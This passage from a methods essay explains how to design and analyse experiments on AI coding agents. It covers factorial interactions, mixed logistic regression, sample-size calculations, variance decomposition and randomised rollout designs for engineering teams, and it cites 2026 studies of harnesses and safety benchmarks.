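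*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) fully crosses its three factors, giving 27 conditions. It defines the interaction as the actual score minus the sum of the baseline and the three separate effects. This difference measures the total departure from the additive model, but it combines the three pairwise interactions with the three-way interaction, so it can't show which factors interact.

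### The regression

Let *p* be the probability that a run on task *t* ends in an escaped error. The variables *s* (strong model), *d* (documentation), *c* (checks) and *g* (governance) are each −½ at the low level and +½ at the high level. A mixed logistic regression is then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*s* + β₂*d* + β₃*c* + β₄*g* + β₅*sd* + β₆*sc* + β₇*sg* + β₈*dc* + β₉*dg* + β₁₀*cg* + higher-order terms + *u*ₜ + *v*ₜ*s* + *w*ₜ*d* + *x*ₜ*c* + *z*ₜ*g*

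- β₀ sets the overall level of error.
- β₁ to β₄ are the main effects. Each is the change in log-odds from one factor, averaged over all settings of the others.
- β₅ to β₁₀ are the two-way interactions. β₆, for instance, is the effect of checks with the strong model minus their effect with the weak one.
- The higher-order terms are the four three-way interactions and the single four-way one.
- *u*ₜ allows some tasks to be harder than others.
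- *v*ₜ to *z*ₜ allow each factor to help more on some tasks than on others. Similar terms can do the same for the interactions.

The coding changes what the coefficients mean. If the low level were coded 0 and the high level 1, β₁ would be the effect of the strong model with no notes, no reviewer and no approval rule. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of medical trials, describes both kinds of coding for a trial on quitting smoking.

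The regression treats tasks as random effects, that is, as a sample from a larger population. It treats the two models as fixed effects because two are too few to estimate how much models vary. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a protocol for a planned study, treats its two programming languages as fixed for the same reason. Extending the results beyond these two models therefore takes further evidence.

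Few readers can use log-odds directly, so the researchers should convert them into 16 predicted error rates. For each one, the safe way is to predict the rate for every task and then average. Suppose half of the tasks have an error rate of 2% and half 50%. The average is 26%, but setting *u*ₜ to zero gives the rate for a task of middling difficulty, about 12.5%. If checks cut the odds of an error to a quarter on every task, the average falls to about 10%, a drop of 16 percentage points and a ratio of 0.39. The odds calculated from the two averages fall only to 0.33 of their original value, even though the odds on each task fall to 0.25.

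*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides a real example, though its questions concern bias, truthfulness and similar matters instead of coding. Six models answered the same questions directly and through three "scaffolds" (harnesses). One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts and combines the answers. With it, the share of safe answers fell from 75.9% to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 percentage points, which means 1.3 times as many unsafe answers. The odds of a safe answer fell to 0.69 times their former value in the raw totals, and to 0.64 times in a regression that allowed for differences between models and benchmarks.

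The researchers can calculate each pair's interaction from the 16 rates, in points and as a ratio, and get confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks. A wide interval can't confirm that two factors don't interact, so the researchers need to choose in advance the largest interaction that would not matter, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. Gringras used a margin of 2 points.

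A Bayesian analysis can also support a finding of no effect. McMillan tested whether the length of context files and contradictory instructions affected how often an agent obeyed a simple rule. The data were 10 to 20 times as likely if these features had no effect as if they did.

### Why interactions need more data

Suppose the pass rate is about 50%, so one run has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. A main effect is the difference between two groups of *n* runs, with variance 0.25/*n* + 0.25/*n*. To detect 10 points,

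*n* = 2.8² × 0.5 / 0.10² = 392

or 784 independent runs in all. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so four cells contribute their variance and

*n* = 2.8² × 1 / 0.10² = 784

in each cell, or 3,136 in all. Even that is only enough for a large interaction, as when checks remove 20 points of error with one model and 10 with the other. A 5-point interaction would take 12,544 runs.

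Crossing all four factors uses these runs efficiently because each run counts towards every comparison. With 196 runs in each of the 16 set-ups, every pair of factors has 784 runs in each of its four combinations. Correcting for six tests, one per pair, raises the total needed from 3,136 runs to about 4,800. Detecting a 10-point three-way interaction would take 12,544 runs, and a four-way one 50,176, so most studies can only treat these interactions as exploratory.

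How easily a study can tell the three plain models apart also depends on how difficult the tasks are. The table shows two invented cases in which two factors have the same effect individually, and gives the error rate each model predicts when they are combined. The first run count assumes the product model is true, and the second assumes the logistic model is true.

| Error rate with neither factor, and with either one | Additive | Product | Logistic | Runs to reject the additive model | Runs to reject the product model |
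| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, 30% | 10% | 18% | 15.5% | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 80%, 60% | 40% | 45% | 36% | 11,000 | 2,100 |

Moderately hard tasks are better for testing the additive model here, and very hard tasks are better for separating the product model from the logistic model. A study comparing all three should include both kinds of task.

### What pairing by task can and can't do

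These totals assume independent runs, each on a different task. Using the same tasks in every set-up lowers the totals, because each task's difficulty affects every set-up and so cancels out of the comparison.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) measured how much this helps with a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each. The agent failed every attempt on 83 tasks and passed every attempt on 10, so only 35 had mixed results. Variation within tasks was 34% of the variance that independent runs would have. If the same share applied at a 50% pass rate, a comparison on those tasks would need about 270 runs for the main effect and 1,070 for the interaction.

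That calculation covers only the tasks in the study. To generalise to new tasks, researchers also have to allow for an interaction that differs from task to task. Let τ be its standard deviation across tasks, *W* the average variance between runs of one task, *R* the number of runs per task in each of the four combinations, and *T* the number of tasks. Then

variance of the measured interaction = (τ² + 4*W*/*R*) / *T*

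More runs shrink only the second term. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) makes the same distinction between variation among tasks and variation among attempts. The next table uses a *W* of 34% of 0.25 and an assumed τ of 40 points. τ would have that value if the interaction were 100 points, in either direction, on 16% of tasks and zero on the rest.

| Runs per task in each combination | Tasks needed for a 10-point interaction | Total runs |
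| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 392 | 1,568 |
| 2 | 259 | 2,072 |
| 4 | 193 | 3,088 |
| 10 | 153 | 6,120 |
| Unlimited | 126 | Unlimited |

With 100 tasks, no number of reruns would be enough. One attempt at each set-up in the 16-set-up experiment already gives four runs for every combination of two factors. Measuring *W* requires some repeats, but after that the money is better spent on new tasks. In Jarmak, an extreme case, three repeats on five tasks still gave only five paired observations, so a difference has to be 2.78 standard errors to count as significant, instead of 1.96.

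Published advice on reruns can therefore mislead a reader who overlooks what it covers. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that it takes about 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Those numbers account for randomness between runs but not for the choice of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran coding agents repeatedly on a single task and estimated that it takes about 21 runs per configuration to detect a model upgrade, and 39 to 113 to distinguish agents that use the same model. The upgrade helped one agent more than twice as much as it helped the others, but one task can't show whether that would happen elsewhere.

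### What a share of the variance means

Some studies report how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in five harnesses three times each on 107 medical tasks, none of them coding. For each kind of task, they split the average score of model *m* in harness *h* on one run into

score = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

Here μ is the overall average, αₘ is the model's average minus μ, and βₕ is the harness's average minus μ. The interaction γₘₕ is whatever remains of the pair's average after subtracting μ, αₘ and βₕ, and ε is the difference between one run and the pair's average. Squaring each part and adding over all runs gives

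SS(total) = SS(model) + SS(harness) + SS(interaction) + SS(runs)

The equation holds because every model ran in every harness equally often. Dividing by the total gives the shares, which averaged 58% for the model, 12% for the harness, 12% for the interaction and 18% for differences between runs.

The shares of variance depend on the scale, as any interaction does. In the earlier example with error rates of 40%, 10%, 10% and 2.5%, the product model fits perfectly, but when errors are measured in percentage points, capability and checks each account for 42% of the variance and their interaction accounts for 15%.

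Comparisons of harness and model effects also depend on which models and harnesses the researchers choose. On questions about long patient histories, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model when all five models were included, but 1.45 times as much when only three were. Wang and colleagues cite a harness-to-model ratio of 7.8 from a coding experiment with three leading models. Including one very weak model in a study would make capability look more important even if the harness worked the same way.

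Gringras found that the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in safety results. This isn't comparable to the 12% for medical harnesses, because the 0.5% is a share of the variance in individual yes-or-no answers, most of which comes from chance and differences between questions. On that measure, even raising a pass rate from 45% to 55% explains only 1% of the variance.

A tiny average share can also hide large effects. DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy on the TruthfulQA benchmark differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffolds. Map-reduce caused most of that gap, partly because it usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split up a question. On another benchmark, which tests whether models resist agreeing with the user, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, but the average change across five models was 0.4 points.

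More tasks don't solve this problem if the study has too few harnesses. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted a mixed logistic regression to nine benchmarks on a public leaderboard. Only some of these involve coding; others cover web browsing and customer service. They define the reliability of a ranking of models as

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/*T* + σ²(model × harness)/*H* + σ²(residual)/(*TH*)]

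where *T* is the number of tasks and *H* the number of harnesses. Each σ² is a variance, and a reliability of 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models. As *T* grows, the term for model and harness stays where it is. If that variance equals the variance between models, two harnesses limit reliability to 0.67 however many tasks there are, while eight allow 0.89.

On the real leaderboard, reliability was at least 0.935 for ranking specific model-harness pairs, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking models. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. Likewise, the 16-set-up experiment can show how one set of notes and one reviewer affect two models, but a general claim about context or verification needs several sets of notes and several reviewers.

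*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) gives another reason to test more than one setting. It compared three small models on questions about bias, truthfulness and refusals, again not coding, and changed only details such as the prompt and the scoring method. On one benchmark, every possible ranking of the three models appeared under some setting.

### Designs for working teams

A benchmark can't reproduce deadlines, tired reviewers or a codebase that changes for months. A company can study these without permanently splitting its staff into two groups, for example by giving teams a stronger model in random order. If six of 24 teams receive it each month, the teams still waiting can be compared with those that have it. Random order rules out the possibility that better-organised teams adopted the model first, which the comparison of repositories with and without AI configuration files could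 not rule out.

Within each team, the company can also assign individual pull requests at random to a brief or a thorough review. Together, the two designs measure whether thorough review prevents more escaped errors before the upgrade or after it. Thorough reviews of some changes leave less time for others, so to include this effect the company would have to assign a review policy to a whole team for a month. For governance, it can compare two acceptable safeguards, such as approval before a deletion and a delay during which anyone can cancel the deletion, without leaving any live system unprotected.

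Changes from the same team resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent changes. If *m* is the number of changes per team and ρ is the correlation between them, the sample needed for a comparison between teams grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 200 changes per team and a correlation of only 0.02, that factor is about 5, so 4,800 changes from 24 teams provide about as much information as 960 independent ones. The comparison of brief and thorough reviews loses much less information, because every team does both kinds of review.

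When researchers cannot randomise, they may be able to use an existing rule. For example, if changes of more than 200 lines need a second reviewer, they can compare changes just above and just below the limit. These should be similar in other ways, unless developers or agents split their work to stay under it. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a weaker but widely available method, comparing agent-supported and human pull requests within the same repository. It adjusts for their size and allows both the baseline and the agent-human difference to vary by repository. This controls for lasting differences between projects, but not for developers giving agents different kinds of work.

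Whichever design a company uses, it should record more than reverts and incidents:

| What to measure | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Set-up | Versions of the model, harness and context file, with the permissions and checks in force for each change |
| Errors | Experts' judgements of a random sample of submitted changes, including rejected ones, without knowing the set-up |
| Escaped errors | Faults found within a fixed period, such as 90 days, traced to the change that caused them |
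| Harm | Downtime, lost data and repair costs, including those from actions outside any pull request |
| Workload | The number and size of changes, and the minutes of human review for each |

The experts need to look equally hard for faults in every group, and the company has to log sessions in which nothing went wrong so that it can calculate incident rates.
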